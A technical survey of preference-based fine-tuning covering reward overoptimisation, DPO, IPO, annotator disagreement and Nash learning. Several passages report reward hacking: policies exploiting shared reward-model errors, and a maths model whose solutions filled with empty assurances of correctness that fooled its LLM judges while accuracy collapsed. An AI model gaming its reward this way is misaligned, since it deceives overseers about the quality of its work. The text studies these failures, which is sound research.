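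Capping can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system that would have no incentive to avoid very large losses if its rewards were clipped. Capping the average reward instead of each score doesn't help, since a policy can reach that cap with a few enormous scores while staying close to the reference model.

### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of reward overoptimisation. Human labels are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90% of them. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the larger model's score. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$, they fitted the curves

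$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the method and the reward model.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that $d$, which is four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting value at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. If both peaked at 4 nats, the gain would be gone by 16 nats for best-of-n and 30 for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with $n$ up to 1,000, which then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning formula has infinite slope at $d = 0$, so they do not expect it to hold there.

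Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of true reward against KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping training early. For a given true reward, the penalty increased the proxy's overestimate. They warn that these results may be sensitive to training settings. The shared curve agrees with the exact theory in one respect, since changing $\beta$ only chooses a point on the curve of optimal policies for the proxy. A well-chosen penalty can stop the policy near the peak of true reward, but finding the peak requires some measure of true reward.

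Kwa and colleagues note that these curves seem to conflict with their own results, since independent, light-tailed errors would not make the true reward fall. They suspect that errors and quality are related, so that text with a large positive error tends to be bad in other ways. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to reward models failing on text unlike their training data. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after the extra length stops helping.

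*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, measuring quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the reference model, but did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

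Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one in 2026. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses and, in their model of independent Gaussian rewards, contains no information about any others. The gain in true reward is therefore at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\kappa,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Once $\kappa$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model cannot raise this limit. Ten times as much data extends the useful distance by about 2.3 nats.

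In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak true reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, $\log M$ explained 99.0% and $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%, so the data hardly distinguish the first two. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$.

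The theory of Aouad and colleagues predicts a limit on the gain in true reward, but not the fall after the peak. The proxy in their proof is the average true reward given the data, so a response that the data do not cover gets an average score, and optimisation does not favour it. A reward model trained in the usual way can instead give such responses very high scores.

### The loss depends on exp(error/β)

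For the exact optimum, Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a formula for the true reward lost to a wrong proxy. Let $\pi^*_\beta$ be the optimum for the true reward and $\hat\pi_\beta$ the optimum for the proxy. Since $\hat r = r^* + \delta$, the second is the first reweighted by the error:

$$\hat\pi_\beta(y) = \pi^*_\beta(y)\,w(y), \qquad w(y) = \frac{e^{\delta(y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[e^{\delta/\beta}]}.$$

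The weights $w$ average 1 under $\pi^*_\beta$, so the loss is a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi_\beta}[r^*] = -\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*_\beta}\big(r^*, w\big).$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues write the same quantity as a covariance under the reference model. They conclude that the error's impact grows exponentially as $\beta$ falls. This is true of the weights before normalisation, but the loss also depends on which responses have the errors. The loss is zero if the error is the same for every response, and negative if the proxy exaggerates real differences, because the policy then moves further in the right direction than it would with the true reward at the same $\beta$.

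In the three-response example, the true rewards are again 0, 1 and 3, and the reference probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The table gives the expected true reward when the proxy is correct and when it scores the poor response 2 or 4 points too high.

| $\beta$ | Correct proxy | Poor response scored 2 | Poor response scored 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
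| 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 3.00 | 2.39 | 0.004 |

With an error of 2, the excellent response still has the highest score. The loss grows from 0.06 at $\beta = 10$ to 1.71 at $\beta = 0.5$, then shrinks to 0.61 at $\beta = 0.25$ and disappears as $\beta$ approaches zero. With an error of 4, the poor response has the highest score, and the true reward falls towards zero as $\beta$ shrinks. The outcome at small $\beta$ therefore depends on which response the proxy ranks first.

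Monteiro Paes and colleagues also bound the loss using the root mean squared error under the reference model:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi_\beta}[r^*]\big| \le \frac{e^{2B/\beta}}{\beta}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r^*)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\delta^2]},$$

for rewards between $-B$ and $B$. With $B = 10$, the first factor is 0.74 at $\beta = 10$ and 485 million at $\beta = 1$. The bound is therefore informative for a strong penalty and says almost nothing for a weak one.

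The training data cannot reveal some large reward errors. Suppose labelers compare refusals only with other refusals, and direct answers only with other direct answers. Adding a constant to the scores of all refusals changes none of the compared differences, so the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same. The constant does change the optimal policy, though, which it would not if it were added to every response to a prompt. If refusals score 1 point too high relative to answers, then at $\beta = 0.1$ their odds rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that developers should therefore collect information about how much better one response is than another. Comparing refusals with direct answers would also reveal this particular error.

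### Averaging several reward models

A common remedy is to train several reward models and optimise their average. Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume that $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are independent draws from the same distribution of reward models, that all rewards are bounded, and that $\mathbb{E}[r_i(y)] = r^*(y)$ for every response $y$. They prove that the expected gap in true reward between the optimum for the average and the optimum for $r^*$ then shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

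Independent errors with mean zero partly cancel, so the root mean squared error of the average of $n$ models is that of a single model divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Applying the previous bound to this error proves the theorem. The result keeps that bound's constant, which is so large at small $\beta$ that the theorem guarantees little for any realistic number of models.

The condition that errors cancel on average is even more restrictive. If every reward model shares an error $b(y)$, the average converges to $r^* + b$, and adding models cannot remove the loss that $b$ causes. In the opening example, suppose that one of ten reward models overrates the rare response by 20 and the others score it correctly. The average error is 2, and the optimum at $\beta = 1$ gives the response about seven times in a million. If five of the ten make the same mistake, the optimum gives it 2% of the time, and if all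 ten do, it gives it 99.8% of the time. Reward models trained on the same comparisons learn the same labeler shortcuts, so they will share some errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover systematic errors.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much reward models' errors differ. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on each of three tasks. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet for summaries and for dialogue, when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time. Disagreement between the models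 grew as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, especially with a weak KL penalty.

Ensembles of five reward models did better than single models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The ensembles also improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence, which the KL penalty did not do in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues still found reward hacking where all the members made similar errors. Summaries became too short when the reward measured factual accuracy and too long when it measured general quality, and the dialogue model overused formulaic answers.

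Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found the same limit in mathematics. Their reward was the log-probability that a language model would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. The loss they describe has no KL penalty. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics problems improved from about 30% accuracy to over 90%, but with much longer training its accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Its solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was correct. Averaging the judgements of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the trained model found patterns that most of the judges accepted. Giving the judge the correct answer for 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

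## Learning the policy directly from comparisons

The standard method fits a reward model to comparisons and then trains the language model to increase that reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which merges the two steps by training the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

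### Reading the reward off the policy

Taking logarithms in the formula for the tilted distribution, as in the derivation of the exact reward gain, expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry probability that a winner $y_w$ beats a loser $y_l$. Let

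$$h_\pi(y_w, y_l) = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The predicted probability is then $\sigma(\beta h_\pi)$, and fitting it to the data by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

$$L(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\pi(y_w,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. Computing the loss for each comparison requires only the log-probabilities of the two responses under $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

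A gradient step raises $\log\pi(y_w)$ and lowers $\log\pi(y_l)$, with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h_\pi)$. The factor $\sigma(-\beta h_\pi)$ is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong outcome, so comparisons it already predicts well have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

In the earlier example, the poor, fair and excellent responses have rewards 0, 1 and 3 and reference probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the policy has one adjustable score per response, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Training starts at the reference model, where $h_\pi = 0$, so the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the excellent response to the poor one is 50%. A labeler then does prefer the excellent response. A gradient step of size 1 raises its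 score by 0.5 and lowers the poor one's by 0.5, which changes the response probabilities to 0.561, 0.330 and 0.109. The predicted preference probability is now 73%, so an identical comparison would move each of the two scores by only 0.27.

If many labelers compare these two responses, 95% of them prefer the excellent one. The upward and downward pushes on the implicit reward gap balance when the predicted preference is also 95%, which happens when the gap equals its true value of 3.

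### What the equivalence proves

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward can be written as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, for some policy $\pi$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term does not affect preferences under the Bradley-Terry model, so rewards of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ can express every preference the model allows. Minimising the DPO loss over all policies therefore gives the same result as fitting an unrestricted reward model to the same comparisons and then solving the KL-penalised problem exactly.

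Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this equality holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is false, provided the reward-fitting loss has a minimum. The stronger claim, that the resulting policy is optimal for the true reward, does require Bradley-Terry, along with a policy class that contains the optimum and comparisons that connect all the relevant responses. The theorem applies only to exact minimisers, not to policies whose training stopped early. DPO also remains vulnerable to a wrong reward, since an error in the implicit reward shifts the policy exactly as an error in a separate reward model would.

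To test DPO as an optimiser, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the known reward. DPO obtained more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores, so PPO must have fallen short of the highest reward possible at that divergence. When 6-billion-parameter models summarised Reddit posts, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

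However, the film-review result doesn't confirm the equivalence. The classifier's labels had no noise, so the more positive text won every comparison. With such labels, the DPO loss has no minimum over the set of all policies.

### When one response always wins

Suppose labelers prefer $y$ to $y'$ every time. Under Bradley-Terry, this requires an infinite reward gap, so the DPO loss keeps falling as $h_\pi$ grows and approaches its lower limit as the probability of $y'$ goes to zero. Azar and colleagues point out that this happens at every $\beta$, so even a very strong penalty doesn't keep the policy near the reference model.

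The problem also arises when true preferences are mixed. If labelers choose $y$ over $y'$ 80% of the time, the true reward gap is 1.39, and the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of $y$ against $y'$ by 4 at $\beta = 1$ and by 1.15 at $\beta = 10$. But if the dataset has only one label for this pair, the observed preference is either 0% or 100%, and the fitted gap is infinite. Even with three labels, all three would favour $y$ about half the time, and the fitted gap would again be infinite.

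Two-stage training fits its reward model by minimising the same loss, so in theory it has the same problem. Azar and colleagues argue that it does better in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite and lets $\beta$ work as intended. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, although stopping training early also limits the gap.

The failure appeared in an experiment with three responses, one comparison for each pair, and a consistent ranking. DPO converged to always giving the top response at every penalty strength tested.

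### IPO: a bounded target

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to how the objective values preferences. Under Bradley-Terry, the reward gap is the log-odds of the preference, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which has no upper limit. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% counts almost six times as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the preference probability itself:

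$$\max_\pi\; P(\pi \succ \mu) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that generated the compared responses and $P(\pi \succ \mu)$ is the win rate of $\pi$ against it. This is the usual penalised problem with the reward $P(y \succ \mu)$, the response's own win rate against $\mu$, so its optimum is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \mu)/\beta}.$$

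The reward lies between 0 and 1, so no response can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference model. With two equally likely responses, one of which always wins, IPO gives the winner a probability of 0.51 at $\beta = 10$, 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.993 at $\beta = 0.1$. DPO gives it a probability of 1 in each case.

Like DPO, IPO trains on comparisons alone. Its loss is the average of

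$$\Big(h_\pi(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

Each comparison pulls the log-ratio gap towards $1/(2\beta)$ in the winner's favour. If $y$ beats $y'$ with probability $p$, the average target for that pair is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. The targets for different pairs may be inconsistent, but Azar and colleagues prove that the minimiser matches the optimum above when both responses in each comparison come independently from $\mu$. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes the method's regularising effect to the squared loss, which penalises gaps that are too large as well as too small.

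*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that, because the target is fixed, a policy can have zero IPO loss on a pair and still produce the loser more often than the winner. This happens when the reference model favours the loser by more than $1/(2\beta)$ in log-probability. In the three-response example, the reference model makes the poor response 14 times as likely as the excellent one. At $\beta = 0.5$, a policy with zero loss on that pair still makes the poor response 5.2 times as likely. Reversing the order requires $\beta$ below 0.19.

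IPO also discards information about the size of reward gaps. With the reference model as $\mu$, the poor, fair and excellent responses have win rates of 0.42, 0.64 and 0.91, and rewards of 0, 1 and 3. At $\beta = 1$, the IPO optimum gives them probabilities of 0.640, 0.286 and 0.075, whereas the optimum for the original reward gives 0.294, 0.285 and 0.421. The same $\beta$ has a different meaning in the two methods, because IPO weighs the penalty for moving away from the reference model against win rate instead of reward. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four possible responses, so their experiments do not show whether it is better for language models.

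### Probability can move to responses outside the data

Both losses depend on the policy only through $h_\pi$, the difference between two log-ratios. Suppose labelers compare the excellent response with the poor one but never see the fair one. At $\beta = 1$, any policy that makes the excellent response 1.43 times as likely as the poor one then minimises the DPO loss. A policy that gives the poor, fair and excellent responses probabilities of 0.021, 0.950 and 0.029 therefore has exactly the same loss as the true optimum, although it makes both compared responses less likely than the reference model does.

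To prove that IPO has a unique solution, Azar and colleagues therefore assume that $\mu$ can produce every response the policy can. Without this assumption, they find infinitely many solutions. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses a similar three-response example to show that a minimiser of the IPO loss can have an unbounded KL divergence from the reference model, even though the loss was derived from a KL-penalised objective. This can happen because the penalty averages over the policy's own responses, whereas the loss uses only responses in the dataset.

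Which of these solutions training finds depends on the model and the optimiser. With a separate score for each response, continuing the earlier gradient steps leads to probabilities of 0.248, 0.397 and 0.356. The fair response gains far more than it should, but the excellent one gains too. In a neural network, the scores share parameters, so they can't always change independently. Suppose the only available change lowers the excellent response's log-score by 1 for every 2 it lowers the poor response's. Each step still improves the predicted preference between them, but it also shifts probability to the fair response, which has 98% by the time the predicted preference reaches 95%.

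Huang, Zhan and colleagues describe a related mechanism in which DPO, when the policy class is restricted and the data miss some responses, can wrongly infer a high reward for a missing response and shift probability to it from responses in the dataset, including the preferred ones. They connect this to reports that DPO often makes both the preferred and rejected responses less likely during training. Two possible remedies are a chi-squared penalty and new labels on the policy's own responses.

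The same gap can affect other tasks. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that models trained on a dialogue dataset with DPO or IPO became significantly worse at school mathematics and common-sense questions, which that dataset does not cover. Adding an explicit penalty for moving away from the reference model's behaviour on other data largely prevented the decline.

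### When the policy class cannot express the reward

Because a neural network can represent only some policies, it can also represent only some implicit rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO picks the representable reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. DPO measures closeness by KL divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the true reward is not representable, the reward DPO picks therefore depends on which pairs the developer collected.

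Their example has three responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The reference model gives each response probability 1/3. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can make $y_1$ more likely only by making $y_2$ less likely. If almost all the comparisons are between $y_1$ and $y_3$, DPO raises $\theta$ to fit them, which lowers the probability of $y_2$, the best response. The table gives the results for $\beta = 1$ with unlimited data.

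| Policy | $y_1$ (reward 1) | $y_2$ (reward 2) | $y_3$ (reward 0) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| DPO, only $y_1$ and $y_3$ compared | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.85 |
| DPO, all pairs compared equally often | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 1.17 |
| Best $\theta$ for the true reward with KL penalty | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 1.42 |

DPO can end with a lower reward than it started with, even though the reference model covers every response well, the labels follow Bradley-Terry and the optimisation is exact. This happens when comparisons of $y_1$ with $y_3$ are more than about 3.6 times as common as comparisons of each of the other two pairs, assuming those two pairs appear equally often. Even with balanced data, DPO gains less than half of the available reward.

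Two-stage training would reach the last row of the table, because it fits the reward before it restricts the policy. But this assumes an accurate reward model, and reward models have limited capacity too. So the result shows that restricting the policy class breaks the equivalence, but not that two-stage training is always better.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a correction that adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data. A penalty steers these numbers towards changes in reward that would not alter the best policy in the class, at least near the reference model. In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ is such a change. The added numbers can therefore account for 1.5 of each of these two rewards, which leaves rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the three responses. The policy can represent these rewards, and they favour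 $y_2$ however often each pair appears, provided the comparisons connect all three responses. The guarantee holds for large $\beta$, where the policy stays close to the reference model.

One experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the training questions came from MMLU-Pro, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These gains are consistent with the theory, but the experiment does not isolate the cause, and AuxDPO's extra variables may also help by reducing overfitting. On one test with a 1-billion-parameter model, IPO did better than AuxDPO.

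### Annotators who disagree

All of these methods, including two-stage training, reduce the labelers' judgements to one number per response. Those judgements may depend on something missing from the data, such as who the labeler was or which criterion they applied. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry reward then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, an unrestricted reward function and a small penalty that keeps rewards finite.

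We can see why by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. Ignoring the small penalty, the fitted reward $\hat r$ satisfies, for every response $a$,

$$\sum_b P(a \succ b) = \sum_b \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big).$$

The left-hand side is the Borda count of $a$, up to a constant factor. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $\hat r(a)$ for every response, so a higher Borda count means a higher reward.

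Borda count does not measure how strongly each person prefers an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from an answer that omits the grant, and the other 20% gain 10 units from one that includes it. The average benefit is 2.0 with the grant and 0.8 without it, but the fitted reward is $\log 4 = 1.39$ higher for the answer without it. At $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplies the odds of omission by $4^{10}$, or about a million, so the policy almost always omits the grant even though 20% of labelers prefer the answer that includes it.

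Labelers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 55% of them rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, A, C. A has the highest Borda count, with an average win rate of 0.78 against the other two responses, compared with 0.73 for B. If the 45% claim to prefer C to A, A's average win rate falls to 0.55 while B's stays the same, so B comes first.

If the pairs are drawn from a data policy $\mu$ rather than chosen uniformly, the same derivation gives a reward that ranks responses by their win rate against $\mu$. IPO uses this win rate as its reward, so the exact rewards of DPO and IPO rank responses identically and differ only in the size of the gaps between them. Azar and colleagues report a test with four responses in which DPO chose one that beat a single rival 99% of the time, while IPO chose one that beat all three rivals 75% of the time. If every pair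 is equally common, IPO's choice has the higher average win rate, 0.69 against 0.50, so DPO's exact solution should favour it too. The difference must therefore come from the sampled comparisons or the training.

Siththaranjan and colleagues detect disagreement among labelers by training a model to predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide distribution indicates that labelers would rate the response very differently. Penalising wide distributions made their preference model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

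### Preferences that form a cycle

Some sets of preferences do not fit any reward. If most people prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$, $y_1$ to $y_3$ and $y_3$ to $y_2$, a reward would have to satisfy $r(y_2) > r(y_1) > r(y_3) > r(y_2)$, which is impossible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that most theoretical work assumes that such cycles do not occur.

A cycle can arise even if no individual is inconsistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko et al., 2023) gives an example with three equally large groups. One always prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, another always prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, and the third always prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$. Each group is indifferent between the responses in the other two pairs. Across the population, each of these three strict preferences holds with probability $\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac23$.

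All three responses have the same Borda count, so the fitted rewards are equal. Munos and colleagues instead learn a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This is a game in which two players each choose a policy and the preference model determines the probability that each wins. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing only their own. In the example, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time. A policy that always gives $y_1$ wins half the time on average against it, because it ties with $y_1$, loses to $y_2$ two-thirds of the time and beats $y_3$ two-thirds of the time. The same is true of always giving $y_2$ or $y_3$, so no policy can beat the equilibrium policy more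 than half the time. By contrast, a policy that always gives $y_1$ loses two-thirds of the time to one that always gives $y_2$.

Now suppose the group that prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ shrinks from 33.3% to 30.3% of people, and the other two grow to 34.8% each. The equilibrium gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ 34.8% of the time each and $y_3$ 30.3% of the time. The fitted reward now ranks $y_1$ slightly ahead, and Munos and colleagues stress that maximising it produces a policy that gives only $y_1$. If the group had grown instead, that policy would give only $y_2$. The policy switches this abruptly only without the KL penalty. The fitted rewards are only about 0.03, −0.03 and 0, so with a uniform reference model and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum gives $y_1$ 44% of the time, $y_2$ 24% and $y_3$ 32%.

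### Adding the KL penalty to the game

A preference model can be wrong too. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) explains that it is accurate mainly for responses like those in its training data. Munos and colleagues therefore charge both players for leaving the reference model:

$$P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

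They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies with the quantal response equilibrium of economics. Both players use the same policy $\pi^*$. Against a fixed opponent, each player faces an ordinary KL-penalised problem whose reward is the win rate against that opponent, so

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^*)/\beta}.$$

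This is IPO's formula with the policy itself replacing the data policy $\mu$ as the opponent. The policy appears on both sides of the formula, so reweighting the reference model once is not enough to find it.

In the cycle with equal groups, if the reference model gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $\beta = 0.1$, the equilibrium probabilities are 0.370, 0.493 and 0.137. The policy shifts towards $y_2$, which beats $y_1$, the reference model's most likely response. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to data in which every pair is compared equally often would be the same for all three responses, so optimising it would give back the reference model.

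A policy that always gives $y_2$ still beats this equilibrium 54% of the time. The equilibrium is unbeaten only after subtracting the penalties, and always giving $y_2$ costs 1.20 nats against the equilibrium's 0.11. In general, a rival $\pi'$ can win at most

$$\frac12 + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

of its comparisons with $\pi^*$. For an approximate solution, *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures the shortfall against a given rival on the same penalised scale.

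To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD. At each step, it forms a weighted geometric mean of the current policy and the reference model, then reweights this mixture according to each response's win rate against the mixture. After $T$ steps, with a suitable schedule of step sizes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\beta^2 (T+1)}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, this bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 nats after about 8,000 steps. It applies to the latest policy, whereas many algorithms for games guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges. Using that average would mean storing many copies of the language model, which takes a lot of storage. The proof assumes a separate probability for every response and exact win rates, and a neural network provides neither.

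Munos and colleagues tested an approximate version on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large Google model, PaLM 2, as the judge. The best-performing version trained against a mixture of itself and the reference model, with a small weight on the reference model. Its summaries beat those of a standard reward-trained model 60% of the time and those of a model trained only against itself 59% of the time. A model trained only against the reference model lost to the reward-trained model 85% of the time. It also beat the reference model less often than the reward-trained model did, 94% of the time compared with 99%, despite having trained against it. Imperfect optimisation or a mismatch between the judge and the learned preference model must therefore explain part of the result. The researchers did not tune each method separately, and they warn that the experiment does not show that Nash learning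 is better than reward-based training, partly because the two approaches relied on different learned models.

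## Coverage and the chi-squared penalty: guarantees with an imperfect reward

Developers can usually estimate how large a reward model's errors are on responses from the reference model. The trained policy produces different responses, so a guarantee has to turn one average into another. Let $\delta = \hat r - r^*$ be the error, $\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\delta^2]$ its mean square under the reference model, and $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability ratio of a new policy. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

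$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\delta] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w\,\delta] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\delta^2]} = \sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon,$$

because $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w]$, which is the coverage coefficient $C$.

We cannot improve this bound if $\varepsilon$ is all we know about the error. For any policy, the error $\delta = \varepsilon w/\sqrt{C}$ has mean square $\varepsilon^2$ under the reference model and averages exactly $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ under the policy. The error has this form in the earlier example, where the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million response by 20. There $\varepsilon = 0.02$, and a policy that always gives that response has $C = 10^6$, so the bound is $1{,}000 \times 0.02 = 20$, which equals the actual error.

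A KL limit does not keep $C$ small. *The Importance of Online Data* notes that a policy $\kappa$ nats from the reference model can have a probability ratio as large as $e^{\kappa/\pi(y)}$ on a response $y$. For example, a policy 1 nat away can give a response 10% of the time even though the reference model gives it about once in 570,000 samples. The policy's coverage coefficient $C$ is then about 5,700.

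### A limit for every algorithm

Huang, Block and colleagues prove that some of this loss is unavoidable. Fix a reference model, and choose any $C$ from 16 up to the largest coverage coefficient that any policy has. For every algorithm that uses the reward model and the reference model, there is a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$, and a comparison policy with coverage coefficient at most $C$, such that the algorithm's regret is at least

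$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0004$, this is $\tfrac14\sqrt{0.04} = 0.05$.

A small example shows why. Suppose two groups of responses, A and B, each make up 1% of the reference model's output, and the reward model scores all responses equally. The true reward is 0.2 higher for one group, either A or B, than for everything else. In both cases the mean squared error is $0.01 \times 0.2^2 = 0.0004$, and a policy that answers only from the better group has $C = 100$. The algorithm receives the same reward model either way, and it must answer from one of the groups at most half the time. If that group is the better one, the regret is at least 0.1. The theorem has a smaller constant but holds for every reference model.

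### Pessimism

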